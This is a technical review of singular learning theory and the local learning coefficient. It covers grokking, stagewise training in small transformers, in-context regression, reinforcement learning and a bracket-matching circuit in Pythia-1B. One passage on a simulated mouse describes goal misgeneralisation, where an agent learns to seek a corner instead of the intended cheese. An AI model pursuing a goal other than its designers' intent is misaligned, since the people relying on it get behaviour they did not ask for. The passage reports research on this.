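The stiffness γ has to be chosen by hand. For the loss w² with 1,000 examples, the true value is 0.5. The formula gives 0.498 when γ is 1, but 0.37 when γ is 100 and 0.11 when γ is 1,000, because a stiff spring stops the weights from exploring the valley. If the spring is too weak, the weights may move to a different solution. The size of the neighbourhood matters even in theory. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), enlarging it can never raise λ, because the lowest coefficient anywhere in a region determines the region's coefficient.

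An estimate can also be negative, although the true λ cannot. This happens when w* is not a minimum and the sampler finds settings with a lower loss. Chen and colleagues had this problem with the squares, where some chains fell into a better solution. For their table of estimates, they chose smaller step sizes by hand and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. Even so, the standard deviation for several squares was more than half the estimate. They couldn't tune the sampler this way while following a training run, so some of their staircases dip below zero, though the solutions still came out in the right order.

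Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, ran into both problems in a network with 20,601 parameters that solves a heat equation. The estimate settled at about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random seed tested, which suggests that very different weights can lie in equally flat regions. But the calculation requires an assumed noise level for the errors in the equation. A level of 0.01 often gave negative estimates, and Barajas-Solano chose 1, roughly 300 times the size of the trained network's own errors. With such a coarse tolerance, 9.5 may be a poor description of the region very close to the solution.

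*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localising term ad hoc and proposes measuring the local volume directly. This takes a small number of samples instead of the many passes through the data that SGLD needs to settle. Varadarajan and colleagues doubt that posterior sampling is accurate in large models. They suggest testing it against their exact values for attention heads, but have not yet done so.

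### Skalse's objection

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse accepted the theorems but argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. His example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four. The model meets the theory's conditions, but depending on how the parameters determine the coefficients, an implausible polynomial can be simpler than an obvious one, as measured by λ.

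The same thing happens in an even smaller model. Suppose a program fits a straight line through the origin with slope 1.37 + w². If the true slope is 1.37, the loss near the minimum is proportional to w⁴ and λ is 1/4. If the true slope is 2, λ is 1/2. The theory correctly predicts that this program will learn a slope of 1.37 from fewer examples than a slope of 2, but 1.37 is simple only because somebody wrote it into the model. A low λ shows that a function takes little information to represent precisely in a particular model, not that such functions are the ones that occur in the world.

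In the discussion below *my criticism of singular learning theory*, one defender of the theory split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalise at all, when the usual penalty on parameters suggests that it shouldn't. Singular learning theory comes close to answering this because its penalty depends on λ, which can be small, though there are doubts about finite data and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. The defender conceded that the theory has no deep answer to this question, and that some popular articles about the theory had misled readers.

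Skalse said that the second part was exactly his criticism. He also agreed that his polynomial model is pathological and that a low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks. They still disagreed, mostly about what to study next. The defender thought it was progress to reduce the question to why λ is low for neural networks on natural data, and saw the theory's main value in explaining phase transitions and emerging structure. Skalse preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly, asking which functions take up the most parameter space. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that such a study would count as learning theory for singular models, and that its results could still be related to λ.

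Skalse's objection seems right about what the theorems prove. It doesn't count against using λ to compare solutions within one network, because those solutions share a parametrisation.

### Finite data and gradient descent

Two other gaps affect that use. The expansion is exact only as n goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data, the errors can be enormous in networks with many parameters, and that the theory assumes exact singularities. If the loss is w⁴ + 0.01w², for example, λ is 1/2 because the w² term dominates very close to zero. But for tolerances above about 0.0001, which correspond to fewer than roughly 10,000 examples, the volume shrinks as it would for w⁴, and a sampler would give an estimate closer to 1/4. That estimate is not the λ in the theorem, though it is arguably more useful for predicting how the model behaves with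 that much data.

The other gap is between the posterior and gradient descent. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) points out that gradient descent with a constant step size and noisy batches often behaves approximately like a sampler from a tempered posterior. But a sampler has to run long enough to cross the barriers between solutions, and the autoencoder's missing hexagon suggests that training may not. Wang and Murfet's own method relies on training finding what the posterior favours, and they say that this "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

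Training time also differs from sample size, because a training run usually goes through the same n examples repeatedly. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ only to rank the solutions a network could reach, and treat when it moves between them as an optimisation question. They apply this to networks that learn modular arithmetic, which can fit all their training examples long before they generalise. Another participant in the discussion of Skalse's post used the same task to argue that many people underestimate the gap, since such networks sometimes memorise their examples even though a solution that generalises exists.

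## Modular arithmetic and delayed generalisation

Addition modulo a prime p works like a clock with p hours. With p = 53, for example, 40 + 20 = 7. A network receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols and has to output their sum, so nothing in the input indicates that 41 comes after 40. The full table has 53² = 2,809 sums. Researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest.

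In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on part of a modular arithmetic table could fit their training examples early, do badly on the remaining entries for a long time, and then quite suddenly get almost all of them right. They called this grokking. When the training set contained a large enough share of the table, accuracy on the training entries and the remaining entries rose together.

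Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a one-layer transformer that had grokked modular addition computes its answers. It represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/p, for a few whole numbers k. It then combines the angles for a and b with trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

added up over the values of k. The correct answer scores 1 for every k. With p = 53, an answer that is off by one scores 0.99 for k = 1 but −0.09 for k = 14, so a few values of k together single out the correct answer. The algorithm explains how the network generalises, but not why it takes so long to start.

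### A phase transition in the trained network

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) studies gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, run until the weights follow a Gibbs distribution. The theory therefore describes the distribution that training reaches, but not how long training takes to reach it.

Their simpler example is a target that depends on one direction in the input, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden neuron's incoming weights and that direction. In a suitable limit of large networks, the calculation reduces to a free energy curve for a single neuron. With little data, the curve has one valley, at zero overlap. With more data, valleys also form near overlaps of 1 and −1, and neurons start to occupy them when they become as deep as the one at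 zero. For a cubic coefficient of −0.3, this happens when

u = n²s²/(σ⁴dN)

reaches about 30.2. Here n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden neurons, σ² the noise variance, and s² sets the typical size of the output weights. Doubling the number of examples quadruples u, while doubling the width halves it.

Physicists call such a transition first-order, because the new valleys already exist before they become the deepest. Vapour condensing in a closed container is another example. The pressure falls as droplets form, so the rest of the vapour doesn't condense at once. In the network, neurons that have aligned with the target reduce the remaining error, which weakens the tendency of the others to align. As a result, only some of the neurons are aligned over a range of dataset sizes.

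To test this, the team trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. The standard network had 700 neurons and 150 inputs, and was trained on 3,000 examples. Instead of adding data, they lowered the noise, which has a similar effect in the theory. With these settings, u reaches 30.2 at a noise variance of 0.18, and the networks did begin to learn the cubic part at about that noise level. The distribution of overlaps was also closer to the predicted curve in larger networks. A fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, because it gives all cubic functions equal weight.

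For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues use neurons that square their input. If a neuron's weights for the two numbers are uₐ and v_b, the square of uₐ + v_b contains 2uₐv_b, the kind of product the trigonometric algorithm requires. Before the transition, the kernel gives equal weight to (p − 1)² functions, so learning the task would require essentially the whole addition table. With p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the theory predicts that some neurons start to learn cosine waves when the noise variance falls to 0.227, and that nearly all have learned them by 0.175. The error in the average output falls by 30% between those two values.

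However, this calculation uses every sum as training data, so it has no test set and cannot show a gap between memorising and generalising. It also includes an unusual sixth-power penalty on the weights, which the team added to simplify the equations. The team demonstrated the delay only by experiment, training networks with 700 neurons on 600 examples of the cubic target. Test loss dropped sharply, late in the seven million passes through the data.

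### From initial features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, follow the training run itself. They propose that the network first fits its training set as a lazy network would, using its initial features, and learns better features only later. Their main example is a network with D inputs that learns the square of the input's component in one direction:

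f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + εh²/2

The output depends on the weights only through their average and the matrix of their second moments. The test loss then splits into three parts, which measure how far the weights are from the right overall size, how far they are from the right direction, and how much of the output is linear when it should be quadratic. The initial features favour linear functions, so the linear part grows at first and the test loss rises while the training loss falls. Later the weights turn towards the right direction, the linear part shrinks, and the test loss falls.

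A fixed kernel needs about D² examples to learn such a target, while a feature-learning network needs only about D, so a delay should appear at data sizes in between. In the experiments, the network never generalised with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalised without a delay with 500. The delay should also grow with the mismatch between the initial features and the target, and with the output scale α, because a large α makes training lazy.

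Kumar and colleagues also tested the effect of α in other systems. Lowering α removed the delay in a classifier of handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer like the one Nanda's group analysed. In the transformer, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. These interventions are good evidence for the theory, but the theory predicts only the direction of each effect and gives no formula for how much data a network needs or when it will generalise.

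In earlier explanations, weight decay gradually pushes the network from a memorising solution with large weights to a generalising one with smaller weights. Kumar's team found a counterexample. A network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23, grokked without weight decay while its weights grew. Weight decay may still move a network out of the lazy regime sooner. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads to the feature-learning one, and notes that the change tends to come later and less sharply without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as still unclear.

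On this view, grokking is partly a product of the experimenter's settings. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes it as a special case of poor initialisation, which can be avoided by starting with smaller weights or scaling up the targets. This explanation may not cover every case, because Kumar and colleagues found that their transformer still grokked even though its loss diverged from that of its lazy approximation early in training. They conclude that the transition from lazy to feature learning is sufficient for a delay but not necessary.

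### Two solutions with different learning coefficients

In the singular-learning account, the memorising and generalising solutions have almost the same training loss, so the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient λ. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for λ in a network with K squaring neurons that learns addition modulo p. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, but rescaling the two sets against each other doesn't change the output, so each neuron has only 3p − 1 effective parameters. If all the neurons do different things, λ is half the total number of effective parameters, or K(3p − 1)/2.

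For the memorising solution, they assumed that the hidden weights stay frozen and only the output weights learn. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give:

| Solution | λ |
|---|---|
| Memorising, hidden weights frozen | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalising, 1,024 distinct neurons | 80,896 |
| Generalising, 30 distinct neurons | 2,370 |

The general formula therefore ranks the two solutions in the wrong order. The generalising solution is certain to have the lower coefficient only if the network effectively uses at most 35 distinct neurons. The comparison is also biased against the generalising solution, because freezing the hidden weights leaves them out of the memorising solution's count. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is a reference value and that trained networks may have lower coefficients. Their measurements confirm that the final λ grows linearly with both p and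 K, but a linear trend doesn't establish which solution has the lower λ. The network also has 162,816 weights and at most 2,809 different examples, so a theorem about unlimited data may not describe it well.

The measured curves support the account better than the formulas do. In networks of this size trained from 100 random starting points, λ was estimated throughout training using only the training data. On average, it rose to a peak during memorisation and then fell as test accuracy climbed, although training accuracy hardly changed. But the average curvature of the loss, a simpler measure, peaked and fell in much the same way, so λ added little for detecting the transition itself. The two measures diverged only after the networks had generalised, when λ kept falling to a plateau and the curvature rose.

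### Does the wait follow an Arrhenius law?

In chemistry, the Arrhenius law relates the typical wait for a reaction to the energy barrier that molecules must cross. The wait is proportional to exp(B/T), where B is the barrier's height and T is the temperature, so raising B by T makes the wait about 2.7 times as long. If a free energy barrier separates memorising from generalising, the delay in grokking might follow a similar law.

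Lakkapragada tested a version of this idea in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025). He trained 500 networks on 40% of the table for p = 53, and 168 of them grokked. For each of these, he estimated λ before and after grokking, calculated the difference in free energy, and compared it with the logarithm of the waiting time. The fitted line sloped downwards, which he considered consistent with an Arrhenius law, but the free energy difference explained little of the variation in waiting times.

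Even the slope is hard to interpret. His definitions are inconsistent about the sign of the free energy difference, so it is unclear whether a larger drop in free energy went with a longer or a shorter wait before grokking. Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok may also have removed the longest waits.

A more basic problem is that Lakkapragada measured the free energy difference between the two states instead of the barrier between them. Graphite has a lower free energy than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamonds last because the barrier to becoming graphite is high. He leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

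He repeated the test on 60 small autoencoders of the kind used to study superposition. This time the line sloped upwards, and the waiting times fell into three clusters. The slope reversed when he used a cruder method to detect the transitions, so he called this test inconclusive. His estimates of λ for polynomials of up to degree 1,000 were also below the exact value, which is about half the number of coefficients. He suggests that restricting the inputs to an interval makes the model singular. But two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so it is more likely that some coefficients affect the output too little for the sampler to detect.

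### Early signals of new abilities

The fall in λ might still be useful as a warning that a network is about to gain an ability. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, compared λ with four other measures. He trained transformers on eight tasks, including sorting, multiplication and finding remainders, and counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. The networks trained on newly generated examples throughout, so they were not grokking a fixed training set.

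The measure that did best, RankMe, is the effective number of dimensions that a network's internal activity occupies. If the activity spreads equally over four directions, RankMe is 4. In the smallest model, with 405,000 parameters, the results for the hard tasks were:

| Measure | Changed before the ability appeared |
|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 cases |
| Largest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8, but noisy |
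| Variety of gradients across batches | 8 of 8, but noisy |
| Variety of gradients across examples | 3 of 8 |
| Local learning coefficient | No distinct event |

RankMe's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. RankMe fell sharply in about the first 1,000 steps on every task, and the hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn, so the fall was bound to come first. RankMe also failed to predict which hard task the network would learn next. Billa's count leaves out the smallest model's results on two-digit multiplication, where it never reached 50%.

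The test of λ was weak too. Billa measured it only in the smallest model, with a very strong pull towards the trained weights that may have kept the sampler too close to them. He describes λ in the text as peaking at about step 400 and then declining, but in a figure caption as rising with accuracy. He suggests that λ did worse because it combines tasks that the network learns at different times.

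### Random kicks or slow drift

None of these theories can predict the training step at which a particular network will generalise. Rubin's theory comes closest to a numerical prediction, but it predicts the amount of data, noise level or network width at which the final state changes, not the timing. Kumar's theory predicts which changes will shorten or lengthen the delay before generalisation, and is so far the most useful for controlling it. The learning coefficient reflects the shift to generalisation during training, but nobody has yet used it to forecast when that shift will happen.

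The accounts are partly compatible, since Rubin's transition also takes a network from behaving like a fixed kernel to learning features. But they suggest different reasons for the delay. A network in a shallower minimum may stay there until random noise carries it over a barrier, whereas a lazy network may just be moving slowly towards better features. Kumar's main examples used plain gradient descent without noise, so the first explanation cannot apply to them.

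One could test other networks by copying each one just after it has memorised its training set and continuing to train the copies with different random noise. If the copies have to cross a barrier to generalise, the standard deviation of their waiting times should be about as large as the mean, and the waiting times should grow rapidly as the noise decreases. If they are drifting, they should generalise at about the same time, and reducing the noise should make little difference.

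Testing the singular-learning account requires varying the amount of data. Researchers could measure the loss and λ of both solutions, calculate the smallest training set for which the generalising solution should dominate, and sample from the posterior to check, as Chen and colleagues did with pentagons and hexagons. The prediction would also have to be more accurate than one based on the size of the weights or on curvature.

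## Small transformers followed through training

When a network starts to compute something more complicated, its learning coefficient λ should usually rise. Plotting λ against training time might therefore show when a network changes, even if researchers don't know what to look for. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

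One small transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each sequence has its own hidden task, a list of numbers t. The sequence consists of inputs x, each followed by an output y = t·x plus noise, and the transformer has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Its weights don't change while it processes a sequence, so it has to infer the task from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning.

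The other was a language model with about 3 million parameters, two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. It learned to predict the next token in part of the Pile, a large collection of text.

### Stages in the learning coefficient

The team saved copies of each network during training, estimated λ for every copy, smoothed the curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They put a stage boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. The idea comes from Bayesian learning, in which the posterior can stay near one solution for a while and then move to another with a different λ. A plateau in the curve might mark a similar pause in training. The boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the saved copies and the definition of "close to zero". Once the team had fixed these, a program could find the boundaries.

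The team then looked for changes in the language model that matched the boundaries, using measures that do not involve λ:

| Training steps | What the model learned | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one | Its predictions came closest to the counted frequencies of token pairs at about the end of this stage |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | It got much better at completing them than at predicting other text, and removing information about token positions began to hurt |
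| 6,500–8,500 | To look back one token | On random sequences, two first-layer heads paid more attention to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | To continue repeated patterns | On random sequences, two second-layer heads attended to earlier occurrences of the current token, and predictions late in a text improved relative to early ones |
| After 17,000 | Nothing the team could identify | |

The induction circuit forms during the third and fourth stages. The first-layer heads record at each position which token came before it. A second-layer induction head can then find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. For example, after these stages the model was better at completing the name "Dursley" (split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley") once it had already appeared in the text.

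In the first stage, which lasted 1,000 steps, the regression model learned to predict zero for every output, which is the best guess without using the examples. In the second stage, up to step 40,000, it learned to use the examples. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, λ fell. The model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many of the weights that rescale its final signals also went to zero, so its output came to depend on only a few directions in the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in λ. They found no significant change in a fifth stage.

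The stages were fairly repeatable. The first four stages of the language model appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, although the last one split further in three of them. All five runs of the regression model had the same five stages. The regression model's loss curve clearly showed two of its four boundaries, and measures of curvature showed only one, so λ provided information that these simpler measures did not.

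The word "drives" in the paper's title is stronger than the experiments support. They show that changes in λ roughly coincide with other changes, and the team leaves the question of cause to future work. The team also chose what to look for after finding the boundaries, and researchers already knew about induction circuits. λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has usually not reached. A strong pull towards the current weights made the estimates stable, but nobody has explained what they measure away from a minimum.

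### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

Transformers that learn regression in context can generalise first and memorise later, the reverse of grokking. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* with a fixed list of M tasks. Each training sequence used a task from the list, with new inputs and noise. The inputs had eight dimensions, each sequence had 16 input-output pairs, and the transformers had 2.65 million parameters.

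There are two ideal methods for this problem. The general method is ridge regression, which assumes that a task could be any list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The specialised method averages the M known tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far.

Suppose the inputs have one dimension, the list contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.125. After seeing x = 1 and y = 0.8, the general method estimates a slope of 0.71 and the specialised method estimates 1.00. The specialised method is better if the slope comes from the list. But if the true slope is 0.5, more examples will bring the general estimate close to 0.5, while the specialised estimate will stay near 1.

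Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and one on an unlimited supply of tasks. With up to 128 tasks, the finished transformer behaved like the specialised method, and with 362 or more it behaved like the general one. With 16 to 128 tasks, the transformer first became more like the general method and then less like it, so its error on new tasks fell and then rose. Madhur Panwar and colleagues had already reported this pattern.

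To follow the change, the team recorded each transformer's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training, and used principal component analysis to find the two main directions in which they varied. One direction largely separated the general method from the specialised one. Transformers with short task lists moved directly towards the specialised method, while those with longer lists curved towards the general method on the way. The two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation.

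The free energy formula suggests why the order differs from that in grokking, where the two solutions have almost the same training loss. Here the specialised solution has a lower loss because the same tasks keep coming back, but storing a long list makes it more complex. If its loss is lower by ΔL and its λ is higher by Δλ, the posterior switches to it when

n/log n = Δλ/ΔL

A longer list should raise Δλ, and it also lowers ΔL, because a large set of random tasks resembles the normal distribution it was drawn from. With made-up values of Δλ = 20 and ΔL = 0.01, the switch comes at about 19,800 examples. With Δλ = 40 and ΔL = 0.002, it comes at about 248,000. If the list is very short, the specialised solution has both the lower loss and the lower λ, so there is no reason for training to pass through the other solution first.

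The measurements mostly agree with the explanation. The gap in loss between the two ideal methods shrank as M grew. Among transformers that ended up specialised, λ rose with M and passed the value for the general solution at about the list length where the detour began. This result supports the explanation because it could have turned out differently. However, the team expected λ to keep rising above 32 tasks, and it did not, perhaps because the transformers only partly implemented the specialised method.

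The formula also implies that the specialised solution should eventually replace the general one for any finite list of tasks, but transformers trained on 362 or more tasks kept the general solution throughout training. The team considers several explanations, including too little training, too little capacity and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, but doesn't settle on one.

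The general solution might also come first because it is faster to learn. Carroll and colleagues mention a model by Alex Nguyen and Gautam Reddy that explains a similar reversal in classification partly by this difference in speed. To test the free energy explanation against this alternative, researchers could use the losses and λs to calculate the switching point for several list lengths. They would need to convert training steps into a number of examples n, but they could fit that conversion on one list and then predict the switching points for the others.

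### How many tasks make a model general?

The statistical mechanics of learning gives a number for a simpler version of the same problem. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, study an attention layer without the usual normalisation. Apart from one extra term, its prediction is

ŷ = x_new · Γ · (average of y·x over the examples)

The average points roughly along the hidden task, and Γ is a learned matrix with about d² entries for d-dimensional inputs. Training reduces to ridge regression on the entries of Γ, so Lu and colleagues can calculate the result without following a training run. They let d grow large, with the number of tasks and the number of examples in each sequence proportional to d, and the number of training sequences proportional to d². They use random matrix theory to calculate the error on familiar and new tasks.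 Parts of the derivation aren't rigorous, but simulations with d around 100 closely match the formulas.

In the limit of long sequences and plentiful training data, the extra error on new tasks with k training tasks is

(1 − k/d) · [1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)] if k is less than d, and zero if k is greater

Here ρ is the noise variance and c depends on the ratio of training data to sequence length. With little noise, the bracket is close to 1. If d is 100, the extra error is about 0.5 with 50 tasks, 0.1 with 90 and zero above 100, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. Intuitively, 50 tasks span only 50 of the 100 dimensions, so on average half of a new task lies in directions the training tasks didn't cover. With shorter sequences, the extra error shrinks gradually, roughly in proportion to d/k.

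The theory also predicts double descent, with error peaking when the number of training sequences is about d², or 10,000 for d = 100. In experiments with full transformers, including some with the usual attention and MLPs, the number of sequences at the peak also grew in proportion to d².

For Carroll's eight-dimensional inputs, Lu's threshold would be eight tasks, far below the 362 at which the finished transformers became general. But a full transformer can approximate storing a list of tasks and comparing each one with the examples, which Lu's layer cannot do. The threshold is closer to the number of tasks at which the detour began. Carroll's transformers first showed a partial dip in error on new tasks with lists of six and eight tasks, and a full dip with 16. This match may be a coincidence, since the experiment tested only eight-dimensional inputs. If it is real, the detour should begin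 at about twice as many tasks when the inputs have 16 dimensions.

Lu and colleagues can calculate a threshold from the design of the problem, but their model does not cover a general solution that appears and then fades. The free energy formula describes that sequence, but researchers can use it only after measuring λ in trained networks.

### One head and one kind of text at a time

A single value of λ for a whole network can't show which part changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated λ by letting only one head's weights vary while the rest of the network stayed fixed. They also calculated the loss on a chosen kind of text. The definition and the sampling method are otherwise unchanged.

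They applied this to the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' λ curves started out similar, then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' functions, which the team had identified independently by examining attention patterns and removing heads. Second-layer heads with a low λ tended to follow simple rules, such as induction. Those with a high λ had memorised many multigrams, common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent.

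The two induction heads had almost the same λ on ordinary text, but one had a much higher λ on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would specialise in patterns common in code. They then removed each head to see which patterns the model predicted less well. The patterns most affected by removing the head with the higher λ contained more punctuation and special characters than those most affected by removing the other.

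The team identified the multigram circuit through a similar comparison. A one-layer transformer can predict only simple multigrams, so they used one to generate text and measured every head's λ on that text. From about the third stage of training, λ on this simple text fell relative to λ on ordinary text. The first-layer multigram heads showed some of the largest falls, which was surprising because removing them still mainly harmed multigram prediction. The team suspected that these heads were forgetting simple multigrams and starting to supply information to second-layer heads that handled more complicated ones.

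Three checks supported this:

1. One second-layer head specialises in closing brackets. At the end of training, removing a particular first-layer head damaged the same kind of prediction. At step 8,500, removing it had damaged different multigrams.
2. The team altered the first-layer heads' signals only along the path into the bracket head. For nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the time they expected. For unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training.
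3. The second-layer multigram heads increasingly read from the directions in the residual stream to which the first-layer ones write, and these connections strengthened together.

The second check is the strongest because it intervenes on the proposed connection, but it covers only one receiving head and uses artificial sentences. Researchers could have found the circuit by testing every pair of heads, but they used λ to decide where to look. Wang and colleagues say they have reason to believe that their λ values put the heads in the right order, but they do not claim that the values themselves are accurate.

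### From loss to regret

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, published in January, extend the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average return and the agent's own. The number of examples n becomes the number of episodes. Since earlier versions of the agent produced many of these episodes, the formula reweights each one by how likely the policy under consideration would be to produce it. Free energy is then approximately

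n · regret + λ log n

The proof requires that no episode can do better than the optimal return from its starting point. This holds, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. For suboptimal policies, the proof needs a further condition that researchers must check case by case.

The team predicted that regret would fall in sudden steps during training and that λ would rise at each step. They tested this with a simulated mouse that searches for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Over 25 training runs, the estimates were:

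| Mouse's policy | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Heads straight for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The result agrees with both predictions, but the team chose these settings because they made two transitions most likely. When future rewards counted for more, some agents skipped the second policy. λ also fell gradually late in the third phase of every run, although the policy hardly changed.

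Elliott and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a different goal from the one its designers intended. If training stopped in the second phase, the mouse would seek the corner. On their account, such a policy can last a long time because it is simpler than policies that earn more reward.

### Does a change in λ mean a new circuit?

Murfet co-authored all four studies that measured λ, so tests by other researchers are especially useful. In 2026, a researcher described one such test in a forum post, using small autoencoders like those Elhage and colleagues built to study superposition. The researcher studied a jump in the effective number of dimensions the network used, from about 1.81 to 2. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings had a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, λ was higher at the jump than at other, randomly chosen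 times.

The researcher then made the features less sparse, so that the network kept only two of them, with no superposition and no jump. The overall drift in λ in this run was about three times as large as with the original settings. With the original settings, individual features emerged around step 700, well before the jump, but the detectable change in λ coincided with the jump.

This rules out using the size of a change in λ to detect circuits. It doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts that λ will change whenever the solution becomes more or less complex. A network that learns two features has still learned something, so its λ can change too. The test also used total drift instead of Hoogland's plateaus and didn't include transformers. But the transformer and mouse experiments support the same objection, because λ fell for long periods in both without any new ability appearing.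 A change in λ is a reason to investigate a network, but only interventions like Wang's can show whether a circuit has formed.

None of these studies forecast both what a network would learn next and when. Hoogland's team interpreted their stages after finding them, and Panwar's team had seen the general solution fade before Carroll's team explained why. Elliott's team did state their predictions before reporting the experiment, but other researchers had already seen stages in reinforcement learning, and the theory did not predict the mouse's three policies. Wang's team came closest, reasoning that cooperation between the two layers would probably emerge in the third stage, when the model stops behaving like a one-layer transformer. They then found signs of it beginning around the end of that stage, but they already knew the stages from the earlier study.

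## A bracket-matching circuit in a one-billion-parameter language model

Murfet and his co-authors measured λ in transformers small enough that they could separately work out what many of the heads did. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tried a similar comparison in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters whose developers released copies from 154 points in its training. They asked whether the components that matter most to a computation also have the most tightly constrained weights, and whether importance and constraint change together during training.

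The computation studied is closing brackets. A program generates correctly nested strings, such as ( [ ] ), from four types of bracket, with at most 16 open at once. Wherever a closing bracket comes next, the model should predict the partner of the most recent bracket that is still open.

A simple algorithm solves this task by adding each opening bracket to a list, called a stack, and removing the last entry at each closing bracket. The experimenters therefore know the correct value of every intermediate quantity, such as the nesting depth, at every position. Pythia-1B also learns the task gradually, so they can follow how the ability develops. But other researchers had found that transformers can solve such tasks without attending to the top of the stack, and can represent quantities they never use, so the team had to find the circuit by intervention.

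At the end of training, the model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the tested positions. This figure understates its ability, because 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which were legal at 89% of the positions. When the team compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

### Finding the circuit

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, which makes 144 components. The team set each component's output to zero in turn. They then restored components to a stripped-down model until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. After further tests, they assigned 26 components to five stages:

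1. The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode the current token.
2. The MLPs in the next five layers, with three heads, keep track of the stack.
3. Five later heads read the type of bracket required.
4. The MLP in the twelfth layer converts that type into a closing bracket.
5. The MLPs in the last three layers shape the final prediction.

To check this account, they identified directions in the residual stream that represent the token, the stack, the position and the answer. When they kept only the parts of the components' outputs along these directions, the model retained 76% of its preference on new strings, so the account leaves about a quarter of the preference unexplained. Removing the 24 stack directions from the components that write to them cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model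 uses its representation of the stack.

### Counting constrained directions

To measure the geometry, Ji and colleagues changed one component's weights slightly and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. They used this divergence in place of the training loss. It is zero at the original weights, so every checkpoint, even a half-trained one, is an exact minimum of the divergence, as the definition of λ requires.

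Close to the minimum, the divergence rises roughly as a parabola in each direction. The Fisher information matrix contains the curvatures of these parabolas. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the estimate of the learning coefficient would be

q = ½ Σ s/(1 + s)

with one term for each direction. Here s is the curvature multiplied by the inverse temperature τ and by r², where r is the typical size of the random changes to the weights.

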